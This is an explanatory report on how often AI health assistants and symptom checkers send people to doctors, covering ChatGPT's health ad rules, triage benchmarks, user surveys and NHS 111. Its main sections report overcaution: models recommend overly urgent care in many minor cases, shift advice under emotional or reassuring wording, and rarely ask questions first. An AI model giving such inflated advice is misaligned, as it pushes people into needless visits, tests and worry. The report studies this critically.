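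OpenAI bars these advertisers from making unsupported claims about treatments and from promoting health products that exploit people's distress. It does not place ads in conversations about a sensitive health condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend. It also says it does not target ads using connected medical records, Apple Health data or the conversations that draw on them. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot change the model's answers.

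Someone who asks about chest pain should therefore not see an ad for a heart scan. The rules give less protection to people who feel well, who are the best customers for screening tests. A question about marathon training, better sleep or living longer need not involve any health condition, and OpenAI says that a passing reference to a sensitive subject does not necessarily rule out ads. It is unclear whether an approved seller of blood tests could advertise under such an answer. If so, an ad for a test could appear directly below sound advice against routine testing.

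Such an ad could affect what people do without changing the model's answer. Suppose 100,000 healthy people see an advertisement for a scan and 1 in 200 books one. If 30% of those 500 scans show something unexpected, 150 people have a finding to follow up, even though the assistant never recommended a scan. These figures are invented, and OpenAI has published no data on how many people buy health tests through its ads.

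### When selling helps

A company can profit from a test that saves someone's life. In August 2026 Apple released a video about a triathlete named Connor, whose watch flagged signs of atrial fibrillation during hard training. Doctors then found a heart defect he had been born with, and he had open-heart surgery (MacDailyNews, *Apple Watch ECG saves triathlete's life*, 2026). Apple chose this story as an advertisement, just as OpenAI chose the story of the woman with high blood pressure. Companies don't advertise with stories of wearers who spent months on follow-up tests that found nothing. But Connor's operation was real, and stopping companies from selling such devices would deprive some people of an early diagnosis.

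In *Confessions of a Disease Monger*, the psychiatrist James Phelps (2006) defended awareness campaigns from his own experience. He wrote that drug companies paid him to teach primary care doctors to recognise bipolar disorder, and that he used the money to treat patients who were poor or uninsured. He reported that hundreds of people had thanked him for explaining symptoms that had puzzled them for years, and he could recall no complaints that he had misled anyone. The thanks are good evidence that he helped some people, but the lack of complaints is weaker evidence that he harmed no one, because people rarely find out that a diagnosis was unnecessary.

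People also have a right to information about their own bodies, and some want it even if it is unlikely to improve their health. Moynihan and Henry accept that well-informed people may choose to treat something they once saw as a nuisance as a medical problem. An adult who wants a full-body scan, knowing it will probably turn up something harmless, isn't a victim of disease mongering. But many buyers probably don't know this, since only 20% of the posts about that scan mentioned any harm.

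An assistant could correct this better than most alternatives. It can warn against a test as easily as it can promote one, and the models in the Annals study usually advised against unnecessary care. Unlike an influencer with a discount code, the maker of a general-purpose assistant doesn't usually earn a commission when someone books a scan.

This helps less once someone has bought a test. A person who asks beforehand can learn that experts advise against it and keep the money. Function's members have already paid by the time their 160 results reach ChatGPT. The most useful thing it could then tell many of them is that a few slightly abnormal values, without symptoms, are to be expected and may need a repeat test at most.

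## Do assistants send too many people to a doctor?

All four views depend partly on how often assistants refer people who do not need a doctor. To measure this, researchers give an assistant cases for which clinicians have chosen the right level of care, then count the answers that are too urgent. Results from tests published in 2026 vary widely. In one test, about 5% of the best assistant's answers were too urgent. In another, an assistant recommended a doctor in 65% of the cases that needed only home care. Most of the gap seems to come from differences in test design.

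### Symptom checkers before chatbots

Symptom checkers, which were in use for years before chatbots existed, are websites and apps that ask about symptoms and suggest possible conditions and a level of care. Wallace, Chan and colleagues (2022) reviewed ten studies of 48 symptom checkers in *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools*. Average triage accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% across studies. In two studies of general medical cases, the checkers correctly triaged 80% and 63% of emergencies but only 55% and 30% of non-urgent cases, as one would expect from cautious tools. A study of eye conditions found the reverse, with 39% of emergencies and 88% of non-urgent cases triaged correctly.

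In 2019 Sutter Health, which runs 24 hospitals in Northern California, put a symptom checker from Ada Health on its website. *Use Characteristics and Triage Acuity of a Digital Symptom Checker* (Morse, Ostberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the advice it gave over nine months. Of 26,646 completed assessments, only 273, or 1.0%, advised managing the problem at home. Another 12.9% sent the user to a pharmacy, and 6.1% suggested getting medical advice in two or three weeks. About half recommended medical advice the same day or within three days, and 29% recommended care within four hours, an emergency department or an ambulance.

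The 1% figure alone doesn't show that the checker was too cautious, because nobody checked what care its users needed. People who open a hospital's symptom checker usually have a reason to. Nurses on American telephone advice lines have recommended low-urgency care in 24% to 36% of calls. The checker did so in 20% of assessments, counting pharmacies and visits weeks away as low urgency, so it was somewhat more cautious than the nurses.

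*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a 2026 systematic review, covers studies that checked the advice. The AI tools over-triaged between 8% and 29% of cases and under-triaged between 2% and 17%. One study also tested Ada for comparison and found that it over-triaged 57% of cases.

### The ChatGPT Health test

The most widely reported test of a chatbot began two days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 vignettes based on 30 scenarios from 21 fields of medicine. Each scenario had one version with only symptoms and history, and another that added findings such as vital signs and blood results. Three physicians used published guidelines to choose the right level of care for each vignette.

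The researchers then varied four details: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether something such as a lack of insurance made care hard to get. With 16 combinations for each vignette, they collected 960 responses. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of care every time. For half of the vignettes the physicians accepted only one level, and the results for those were:

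| Right level of care | Vignettes | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health over-triaged 64.8% of the home-care responses and under-triaged 51.6% of the emergencies. It sent none of the home-care cases to an emergency department. In most of the home-care errors, it recommended a scheduled visit within weeks, which was one step too urgent. Some news reports made these errors sound much worse than they were. Futurism's *Grok, Am I Sick?* said that 64% of people who did not need immediate care were advised to go to the emergency room. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) said that 64.8% of "safe individuals" were told to seek immediate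 care.

Readers could also mistake the 35% and 48% in the paper's abstract for failure rates, because the figures come straight after the phrase "most dangerous failures". They are the shares that the chatbot got right.

A scheduled visit is a much milder error than a trip to hospital. In cases that needed only home care, the chatbot recommended too much care in 95.3% of its responses when it was given only symptoms and history, and in 34.4% when it was also given findings such as test results. One vignette described a 24-year-old man who had had a sore throat for three days, had a very slight fever, and could eat and drink. When the vignette included a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection, the chatbot recommended home care all 16 times. Without the test result, it recommended seeing a doctor 13 times out of 16, mainly because strep can look the same as a viral infection.

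People who ask a chatbot about a sore throat have rarely had a strep test, so the 95.3% figure is closer to ordinary use than the average of 64.8%. But it comes from only four vignettes. It also depends on home care still being the right answer when nobody has ruled out strep, and some doctors would want to do the test.

The emergency figure comes from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In all 33, the chatbot told the patient to see a doctor, but within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. It made no such errors in 128 other responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, the body's main artery.

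When the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency for a vignette, the chatbot chose the less urgent one 61% of the time. It tended to recommend a doctor, but not an emergency department, for both mild and serious cases, so it was not uniformly cautious.

A comment from a friend or relative, such as "it's nothing serious", changed the advice in 13.3% of these borderline responses, compared with 3.3% without a comment. Futurism reported that such reassurance made the chatbot almost 12 times more likely to play symptoms down, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the rate of changed advice rose fourfold. Some comments raised a false alarm instead of reassuring, and only just over half of the changes were towards less urgent care. In 30 of the 32 responses that changed after a comment, the new advice was still within the range the physicians accepted.

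### Letters and prose

OpenAI objected that the study misinterpreted how people use ChatGPT Health, according to Futurism. The prompt did differ from ordinary use, since it required the chatbot to answer with a single letter, rely only on the message and ask no clarifying questions.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format matters by running the same 60 vignettes through six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in four formats. One was the original prompt. For another, they rewrote each vignette as a patient might put it, and a physician checked that the meaning had not changed. Two AI judges assigned each prose answer to one of the four triage levels.

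| Format | Answers within the accepted range | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, letter answer | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, prose answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, letter answer | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's wording, prose answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Overall accuracy barely changed with the format, but the share of emergencies that the models appeared to miss was three times as high in the worst format as in the best. This happened because the judges had to assign each prose answer a single level of urgency, even when the advice was conditional. When asked about possible ketoacidosis, for example, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones now, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high. The judges scored this as a visit within 24 to 48 hours. A keyword count suggested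 that 60% of the prose answers made more urgent care conditional on something the patient still had to check or report.

Conditional answers also make over-triage hard to count. Many people with minor complaints get answers like "See a doctor if this lasts more than ten days," which could be counted as either home care or a referral.

The physician who audited the scoring often disagreed with the reference answers. In a review of 15 disputed responses, the physician's own choice fell within the accepted range in only six. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also point out that the symptom-only vignettes kept the level of care chosen for the fuller versions, even though the findings had been removed. They make this point about ketoacidosis, but it also applies to the sore throat vignette.

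The criticism weakens the 51.6% figure more than the 64.8% one. The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, and they used one version of each vignette instead of 16. Because the models generated a new answer for each format, the researchers also cannot separate changes in the advice from changes in the scoring alone. Across all the vignettes, the judges scored about 12% of the prose answers to prompts in patients' wording as too urgent and almost 10% as not urgent enough, a much more even split than in the ChatGPT Health results.

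Ramaswamy's team will test updated versions, according to *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a statement from Mount Sinai, the hospital system where most of the team works.

### Referring before asking

A doctor who hears "I feel dizzy" asks questions before deciding anything. In CARE-BENCH, the test by Hua and colleagues, asking can also be the right answer. They built its 500 cases from medical dialogues, online consultations and clinicians' follow-up questions. The patient's information comes in up to three stages, and the right answer at each stage is one of the four kinds of advice listed in the first section.

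They scored 11 models on 269 stages that they had kept out of the test's development. The models saw each stage twice, once with only the patient's words and once with a short added instruction to be brief, safe and clear about what to do. GPT-5.5 then sorted the answers into the four kinds. Results for four of the models were:

| Model | Unnecessary care, no instruction | Unnecessary care, with instruction | Urgent cases missed, no instruction | Urgent cases missed, with instruction |
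|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.1% | 56.9% | 15.7% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% | 48.0% | 19.6% | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.8% | 35.0% | 15.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 6.5% | 14.6% | 45.1% | 37.3% |

The instruction made GPT-5.5 more cautious and Claude Haiku 4.5 less so. In eight of the 11 models, one kind of error rose while the other fell, and in the remaining three, both rose.

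At 123 of the 269 stages, the right answer did not include seeing a professional. GPT-5.5 recommended one at 53 of these without the instruction and at 70 with it. At the 146 stages that did call for professional care, the number of missed referrals fell from 34 to 8. Most people would probably accept 17 more unnecessary referrals in exchange for 26 more correct ones. But sick patients make up a much larger share of the test than of ordinary use. If nine in ten users needed no care, the same changes in referral rates would produce about seven or eight extra unnecessary referrals for each additional correct one.

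Calling all of these referrals unnecessary is also too harsh. At 74 of the 123 stages, the right answer was to ask for more information, and some of those patients turned out to need a doctor once they had given it. At the 49 stages that called for self-care, the 11 models recommended it 55% of the time on average, and 45% with the instruction. In the study by Kopka and colleagues, members of the public did about as well on their own, recognising 47% of self-care cases.

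When a case called for a question first, the models asked one in only 19% of their answers, or 33.5% with the instruction. Most often they went straight to recommending a non-urgent visit. Asking matters because learning more about the patient can reduce both kinds of error, while changing the threshold mostly replaces one with the other. In one part of the test, Hua and colleagues looked at accuracy at the final stage of each case, when the patient had said everything. Average accuracy was higher there than across all stages, rising from 47% to 59% without the instruction and from 58% to 74% with it. Part of the rise may be because the mix of right answers was different at the final stage.

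The test has technical weaknesses. GPT-5.5 both helped write the cases and sorted the answers, though two human reviewers agreed with its sorting in 95% and 85% of a sample. A limit of about 225 words may have cut short one in seven answers given without the instruction, which would penalise a model that puts its recommendation at the end.

### Nurses, psychiatrists and physicians as the standard

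Telephone nurses follow written guidelines, so researchers can compare a model with a fixed rule. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, gave 566 short notes like those a nurse writes during a call to GPT-5.2. When the model chose among 14 levels of care, its choice was too urgent in 44% of cases and not urgent enough in 10%. When it chose among five broader levels, its choice was too urgent in 25%. Many of the overly urgent choices among the 14 levels were therefore small errors, such as picking the wrong one of two kinds of prompt appointment.

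When the researchers pasted the relevant nursing guideline into the prompt, GPT-5.2 was too urgent in only 4% of cases and not urgent enough in 5%. It could evidently understand the cases, but it usually had a lower threshold for referral than the nurses. Its errors were also consistent, with 12 of the 50 scenarios wrong in all ten runs.

The researchers work for Vstorm, the software company that built the triage system in the paper, so they had an interest in showing that the plain model does badly. The guideline's publisher also wrote the scenarios, each to test a single question in the guideline, which favors the guideline. Vstorm's system got only 41% and 58% right on two sets of vignettes written by other researchers.

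Chatbots show the same lean towards urgency in mental health. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 112 vignettes, split equally among four levels of urgency from routine care to immediate assessment. The models missed 5.5% of emergencies. Of their 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. They overstated the urgency of 54% of the routine cases, 80% of those that needed an assessment within a week and 48% of those that needed one within 24 to 48 hours. About 95% of the errors were off by one level.

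The models that missed the fewest emergencies tended to over-triage the most, which resembles the trade-off in CARE-BENCH. But all of them ranked the cases by urgency fairly well. Weilnhammer and colleagues worked out a simple correction for each model, such as treating some of its "urgent" answers as a lower level. On a new set of messages about the same cases, the corrections raised accuracy without increasing missed emergencies. A developer may therefore be able to reduce over-triage without teaching a model more medicine, though the corrections have not yet been shown to work on new cases.

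Some of these errors were debatable. Fifty clinicians rated the vignettes, and any two of them agreed only 63% of the time. They agreed least about the middle levels, where the models also did worst. The models still tended to overestimate urgency when judged against the clinicians' ratings.

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared five models with ten physicians on cases from sources such as an online forum where doctors answer questions. They asked three yes-or-no questions about each case: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to see a clinician in person, and whether they needed a test, scan or referral. The majority view of three physicians counted as the right answer.

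GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%, but most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. The comparison slightly favored the physicians, because their own votes determined the correct answers.

The gap often widened when the researchers rewrote cases in more emotional or more hesitant language. With emotional wording, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 points and that of Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, fell by 16. The researchers also separately analyzed the cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same after rewriting. In those cases, the physicians' accuracy on whether the patient needed to be seen in person changed by half a point, while GPT-4o's fell by 6 points and Qwen2.5's by 16. A frightened person might therefore get a referral for a complaint that a calmer person could watch at home.

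All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the study is weak evidence about how much current assistants over-refer. Its comparison with doctors is still useful, because an assistant can score as well as a doctor overall and still err more often toward recommending too much care.

### Two tests with little over-triage

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) got very different results in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. In July 2026 they put 150 questions about breathing and the lungs to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 through their public web pages. Two-thirds of the questions came from patients' online enquiries. The chatbots answered in ordinary prose, and two respiratory physicians rated the answers on a five-level scale without knowing which chatbot had written each one.

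| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too urgent | 5.3% | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| Not urgent enough | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Not urgent enough, emergencies only | 8.0% | 16.0% | 22.0% |

Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.5 Flash erred towards too little care more often than too much. These figures support the cautious view more than the claim that assistants refer too many people to doctors.

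*Large language models for late-life depression*, another 2026 test, used a similar scoring method and found a similar pattern. ChatGPT was too urgent in 7.8% of its answers and not urgent enough in 10.0%. Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, was too urgent in 11.1% and not urgent enough in 22.2%. In the psychiatric vignettes in Weilnhammer's test, by contrast, 97% of the errors were too urgent.

### Why the results differ

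Here are the main results together. The percentages have different denominators, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Test | Assistant or model | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health | 65% of home-care responses | 52% of emergency responses |
| Hua and colleagues | GPT-5.5, no instruction | 35% of answers | 18% of answers |
| Janiszewski and colleagues | GPT-5.2, 14 levels | 44% of answers | 10% of answers |
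| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 15 models | 46% of answers | 1% of answers |
| Xiao and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.5 | 5% of answers | 5% of answers |
| *Large language models for late-life depression* | ChatGPT | 8% of answers | 10% of answers |

GPT-5.5 was too urgent in 35% of its answers in one test and 5% in the other. The design of the tests probably explains most of this difference. OpenAI's web version may behave differently from the bare model, but that is unlikely to account for a sevenfold gap.

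The mix of cases is part of the explanation. A third of the respiratory questions were emergencies, which no answer can over-triage. Leaving them out raises ChatGPT-5.5's over-triage rate from 5.3% to 8%. Some of the low-risk questions asked for general information or help managing a known condition, which gives a chatbot less reason to recommend a visit than a new, unexplained symptom does.

Scoring rules matter at least as much. Xiao and colleagues accepted a range of levels where more than one was reasonable, so they accepted 17 of ChatGPT-5.5's answers that did not match the reference level exactly. If all 17 were too urgent, requiring an exact match would have raised its over-triage rate among the non-emergencies to 25%. The physicians also ignored advice that depended on symptoms the patient had not mentioned, so an answer that recommended rest, and a doctor if a fever developed, counted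 as home care. CARE-BENCH was stricter, counting a referral as too urgent whenever the model should have asked a question first.

The results also depend on the choice of reference answer, because nursing guidelines, a panel of physicians and whoever wrote the vignette can differ on when a patient needs a visit rather than home care. This can matter a lot, since in Janiszewski's experiment GPT-5.2's over-triage almost disappeared once it was given the nurses' rules.

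Newer models are not always more accurate. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared older and newer models from four families and found that overall accuracy rose by 25 points for Gemini Pro and 7 for Grok, but fell by 5 for Claude Sonnet and 3 for GPT-5. The product built around a model may matter more than how new the model is. On the ChatGPT Health vignettes, an assistant from OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies, compared with 51.6% for ChatGPT Health. None of the tests described here includes a model released since September 2026, so their rates may not hold for the assistants people use now.

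The respiratory test is the closest to ordinary use in its wording and free-form answers, but it probably understates how often people with a new, minor symptom get a referral. The vignette tests cover such symptoms more directly, but they require a choice of urgency level or count small differences as errors. The true rate for minor complaints probably lies between the results of the two kinds of test. Most errors were advice that was one step too urgent, typically to make an appointment the person did not need.

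In the first section's example, 900 of the 1,000 people asking do not need a doctor, but 480 of them would see one if they decided unaided. If everyone followed the assistant's advice, ChatGPT-5.5's 8% rate on the respiratory questions would lead to 72 needless visits, about 400 fewer than without it. ChatGPT Health's 64.8% rate would lead to 583, about 100 more.

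## Do people follow the advice, and does demand for care rise?

The last two estimates, about 400 fewer needless visits per 1,000 users with one assistant and about 100 more with another, assume that everyone follows the assistant's advice. If only a third of users did, and the rest did what they would have done anyway, the reduction would shrink to about 135 visits and the increase to about 35. The advice would also get fewer sick people to hospital than if everyone followed it.

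### The Oxford experiment

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), the Oxford University trial in which chatbots struggled with real people, also tested what care those people would seek. The researchers gave 1,298 British adults one or two of ten written scenarios and asked what they would do in the patient's place. The five options ranged from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and three doctors had agreed on the right one for each scenario. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a website they trusted, often the National Health Service (NHS) site.

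When given the full scenarios, the models chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases on average. People using those models chose it in less than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group. Random guessing would have been right in 20% of cases. The chatbot users were worse than the control group at naming a condition that fitted the scenario.

All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were. People using GPT-4o and Llama 3 tended to choose slightly more urgent care than the control group did. A randomly picked GPT-4o user had a 53.6% chance of having chosen a more urgent option than a randomly picked control participant (counting ties as half), where 50% would mean no difference. Bean and colleagues did not treat this difference as statistically significant, presumably because they compared three models with the control group and one of them could easily lean that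 way by chance.

The transcripts suggest why the models had so little influence. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but users often didn't include it in their final answers. The advice also varied. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

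The trial is mildly reassuring about over-use, because it found at most a small push towards more urgent care. But participants tended to underestimate how serious an illness was with a chatbot, just as they did without one, which is discouraging for under-use.

Both conclusions are tentative. The participants weren't ill, so their choices didn't reflect the pain and fear that can push people towards a doctor or the lost pay that can keep them away. Most of the ten conditions, which included pneumonia, gallstones and a clot in the lung, call for medical care, so only a few, such as a cold and hay fever, gave participants much chance to choose a needless visit. The models date from 2024, and people may find newer ones easier to use or more convincing. Bean and colleagues want the effect on health services monitored closely as chatbot use grows.

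### What users say they did

In KFF's poll of early 2026, 58% of American adults who had used AI for advice about their physical health said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Nearly six in ten users under 30 did not follow up (36% of all adults in that age group had used AI for this purpose, and 21% had used it without following up). Some of them may have been reassured, but many young users told KFF that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment.

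In another American poll, reported by Raynes and Maese in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, 14% of people who had recently used AI for health said its advice had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days. On a separate question, 19% thought AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, and 22% thought it had helped them identify problems earlier.

West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), the press release for the same poll, converts the 14% into about 14 million people, but 14% of the 66 million users it reports would be about 9 million. It also says that 84% of users "still saw a healthcare provider", which is probably a misreading. According to West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information*, the poll asked whether people had, because of AI, not seen a provider they "otherwise would have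 seen". The 84% probably answered no, and would include people who had no reason to see a provider that month.

The most direct figures on referral advice come from King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026), which surveyed 866 people who had used a chatbot for health advice. Of these, 76% said a chatbot had at some point encouraged them to seek professional advice, and 21% said they had at some point decided against seeking it because of a chatbot's response. Health Tech World's *‘Highly concerning’ poll reveals one in seven preferring AI* (2026) reports that doctors called the findings "highly concerning". They were worried about patients relying on chatbots instead of trained professionals, not about extra visits.

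None of these surveys measures the share of people who saw a doctor only because a chatbot suggested it, the most important figure for needless visits. The 58% in KFF's poll includes people who already had an appointment, and the 76% in the British survey had received encouragement but may not have acted on it. The surveys therefore count visits that chatbots prevented but not those they caused, so comparing the two would give a lopsided picture.

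People are also poor judges of what they would otherwise have done, and of whether a test they avoided was unnecessary. A few of the 19% may have missed a test they needed. The 22% who said they identified a problem early may include people who were overdiagnosed.

Sometimes a chatbot replaces a phone call rather than a visit. A 42-year-old woman in Texas told AP (2026) that she asks ChatGPT about symptoms from her weight-loss injections, when she might once have called her doctor. She can't know whether the call would have led to an appointment, and a survey can't measure it.

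Neither the surveys nor the Oxford experiment used medical records, and none of the studies described here measures whether chatbots have raised or lowered demand for care. The closest evidence comes from an older service, where researchers have linked the advice given to what patients did next.

### England's NHS 111

NHS 111 is a free telephone line in England for health problems that are urgent but not emergencies. Most callers speak to staff with no medical training, who ask questions from a computer program and pass on its advice. Like a chatbot, these staff cannot examine the patient.

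The NHS hoped its 111 telephone line would take pressure off ambulances and emergency departments. *Impact of the urgent care telephone service NHS 111 pilot sites* (2013), an evaluation led by Janette Turner, compared four areas that tried the line with three that did not, over the two years before it opened and the year after. The line made no overall difference to emergency department attendances or the use of urgent care clinics, but ambulance call-outs rose by 2.9% (margin of error 1.0% to 4.8%).

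BMJ's *NHS 111 increases ambulance and urgent and emergency care use* (2013) reports 24 extra ambulance call-outs for every 1,000 calls the phone line triaged. An ambulance service that attends 500,000 incidents a year could have to attend another 14,500. The researchers told the journal that a system designed for staff without clinical training will inevitably err on the side of caution.

A later analysis, Dayan (2017) in *Nuffield Winter Insight Briefing 2*, was much more favourable. In the surveys it used, about 45% of callers said they would otherwise have gone to an emergency department or called an ambulance, but the line sent only about 20% of callers to these services. Dayan estimated that the line could have kept as many as 8 million people away from emergency services over three years.

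The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. Dayan compared NHS 111 with having no helpline, but the pilot areas already had a helpline, NHS Direct, which used far more nurses. Calls to NHS Direct fell by 19% in the pilot areas, so the evaluation largely measured the effect of replacing one telephone service with another. The effect of chatbots will also depend on what they replace. A chatbot's advice may be more cautious than a nurse's, but less cautious than going straight to hospital.

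Part of the difference could also come from callers overstating what they would have done. Dayan acknowledges that people may be "fallible judges" of this. If 45% of callers really would have gone to emergency services and only 20% did, attendances in the pilot areas should have fallen somewhat, unless NHS Direct was already diverting nearly as many people.

### Who did as they were told

Two studies have used records to check whether NHS 111 callers followed the advice. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) linked 3.6 million calls about adults in Yorkshire and the Humber to emergency department visits within 48 hours. *To what extent do callers follow the advice given* (Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues, 2022) checked whether callers in London next used the service that NHS 111 had recommended.

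| Advice from NHS 111 | Yorkshire and the Humber: went to an emergency department | London: next step matched the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance sent | 70% | 67% |
| Go to an emergency department | 69% | 43% |
| See a GP, dentist, pharmacist or similar | 8.5% | 35% |
| Look after yourself | 18% | 81% |

Callers in London followed the advice in 49% of cases. They were most likely to follow advice to look after themselves. That advice is the easiest to follow, but also the hardest to credit to the line, because many of these callers might have stayed at home anyway. A large share of those told to see someone did not go. If chatbot users behave similarly, there will be fewer needless visits than needless referrals, but also fewer sick people reaching a doctor than the number of correct referrals suggests.

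The London figures are incomplete. The line's advice was recorded for only about a third of cases. The records covered out-of-hours GP services but apparently not ordinary daytime surgeries, so a caller who saw their own doctor the next morning would appear to have ignored the advice. *Modelling NHS England 111 demand for primary care services* cites another study, which found that 47.6% of callers sent to primary care made it their first contact. That figure is probably more accurate than 35%.

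Ignoring the advice was often sensible. In Yorkshire and the Humber, about 290,000 callers went to an emergency department after the line had told them to look after themselves or see someone such as a GP. Hospitals admitted 37% of them, compared with only 16% of the callers who went after the line had told them to make their own way there. The people who overruled the line were therefore sicker on average than those it sent. Some of them may have got worse after the call, and the self-care group includes callers who hung up before getting any advice, but callers clearly knew things the questions had not brought out. A more persuasive chatbot could keep some such people at home when they should go to an emergency department.

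Callers report following the advice more often than the records show. In a later survey, 88% of telephone users said they had followed the advice in full. Only about one in eight of those invited replied, and people who ignored the advice may have been less likely to respond.

### The line goes online

That survey comes from a study of NHS 111 Online, a website and app that asks questions and recommends a service without a phone call. It is a closer match for a chatbot, though its questions are fixed. *Impact of NHS 111 Online on the NHS 111 telephone service* (Turner, Knowles and colleagues, 2021) covers the service's first year in 18 areas. More than 60% of users were aged 16 to 34, and most finished within six minutes.

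Officials hoped people would use the website instead of the phone line, but the line did not become less busy. For every 1,000 online contacts, triaged calls rose by 1.3%, which was not statistically significant, and recommendations to attend emergency or urgent care rose by between 4.2% and 6.7%. Turner and colleagues concluded that the website might be creating new demand. Chatbots could do the same if people use them in addition to doctors, as many already do. In the American poll, 59% of recent users said they used AI for research before a visit, and 56% said they did so afterwards.

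The study had no comparison areas, because the website opened across the whole country, so something else may have caused the increase. It also counted recommendations, which online users were less inclined to follow than telephone users. Only 67.5% of online users said they had followed the advice in full. In the week after using the website, 31% contacted no health service, compared with 16% of telephone users, and 7% went to an emergency department, compared with 33%. Telephone users may have been sicker. Only 0.7% of online users answered the survey, which ran into the first months of the pandemic, when many people avoided hospitals.

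NHS 111 Online rarely advises people to stay at home. Of 661,987 sessions completed in April 2024, 8% ended in advice on self-care, 43% in a referral to primary care and 21% in an ambulance or emergency treatment, according to *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service*. The American coronavirus checker, by contrast, advised nearly half of its sick users to stay at home. People can easily discount advice that almost always directs them to a service, which may be one reason so many online users did nothing. Turner and colleagues suggested that reducing over-triage would probably improve users' confidence in the website.

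### Modelling the effect of symptom checkers

Ceney, Tolond and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*, tried to estimate demand from the advice alone. They ran 50 vignettes through 12 symptom checkers and compared the recommended service with British national guidelines, using the average cost of each kind of care. In 51% of the runs that produced triage advice, the checker recommended more costly care than the guidelines did. (The paper's summary mistakenly says 51% of *systems*.)

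This figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results, in which only about 25% of runs gave overly urgent advice. It may include cases where the urgency was right but the recommended service was more expensive, such as an ambulance instead of a taxi to the same emergency department. The figure for minor complaints is more consistent with the other results. In cases that needed only self-care, the checkers recommended a health service 52% of the time, usually a visit to a GP. The rate ranged from 12.5% to 87.5% across checkers.

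The estimate includes all the care people would use if they followed the checkers' advice, even care they would have sought anyway. In Kopka's study, members of the public deciding without help would have sought care in 53% of cases where self-care was appropriate. Compared with that, following the average checker would have added almost no extra care, although following the most cautious ones would have added a lot. Ceney and colleagues called for randomised trials to find out how people actually respond.

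### How a list of causes can frighten people

An assistant can send someone to a clinic by advising them to see a doctor, or by frightening them with a list of possible causes. Ryen White and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft studied this kind of fear, already known as cyberchondria, in web searches in 2009. They found that people who looked up common symptoms often went on to read about rare and serious illnesses, partly because web pages mention those illnesses far more often than they occur.

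A list can do this without containing any errors. Suppose that one in 5,000 people who ask about a certain kind of headache has a brain tumour. An answer that lists tension, poor sleep, dehydration, eye strain and a brain tumour is accurate, but the tumour gets as much space as the tension. Someone who takes the five causes to be about equally likely would overestimate the risk a thousandfold. (The one in 5,000 is invented.)

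MDLinx's *Is AI sending too many people to the ER?* (2026) describes someone with discomfort on the left side of the chest who asks a chatbot, reads about dangerous causes and becomes anxious. Anxiety can cause palpitations, a tight chest and breathlessness, which seem to confirm the fear. If the person goes to a doctor, the doctor may order a test to reassure them.

A chatbot could break this loop more easily than a search engine, because it can say how likely each cause is and ask questions that rule some out. It could also make the loop worse, because its answer, unlike a list of links, reads as though someone has listened to the person and reached a conclusion about their case.

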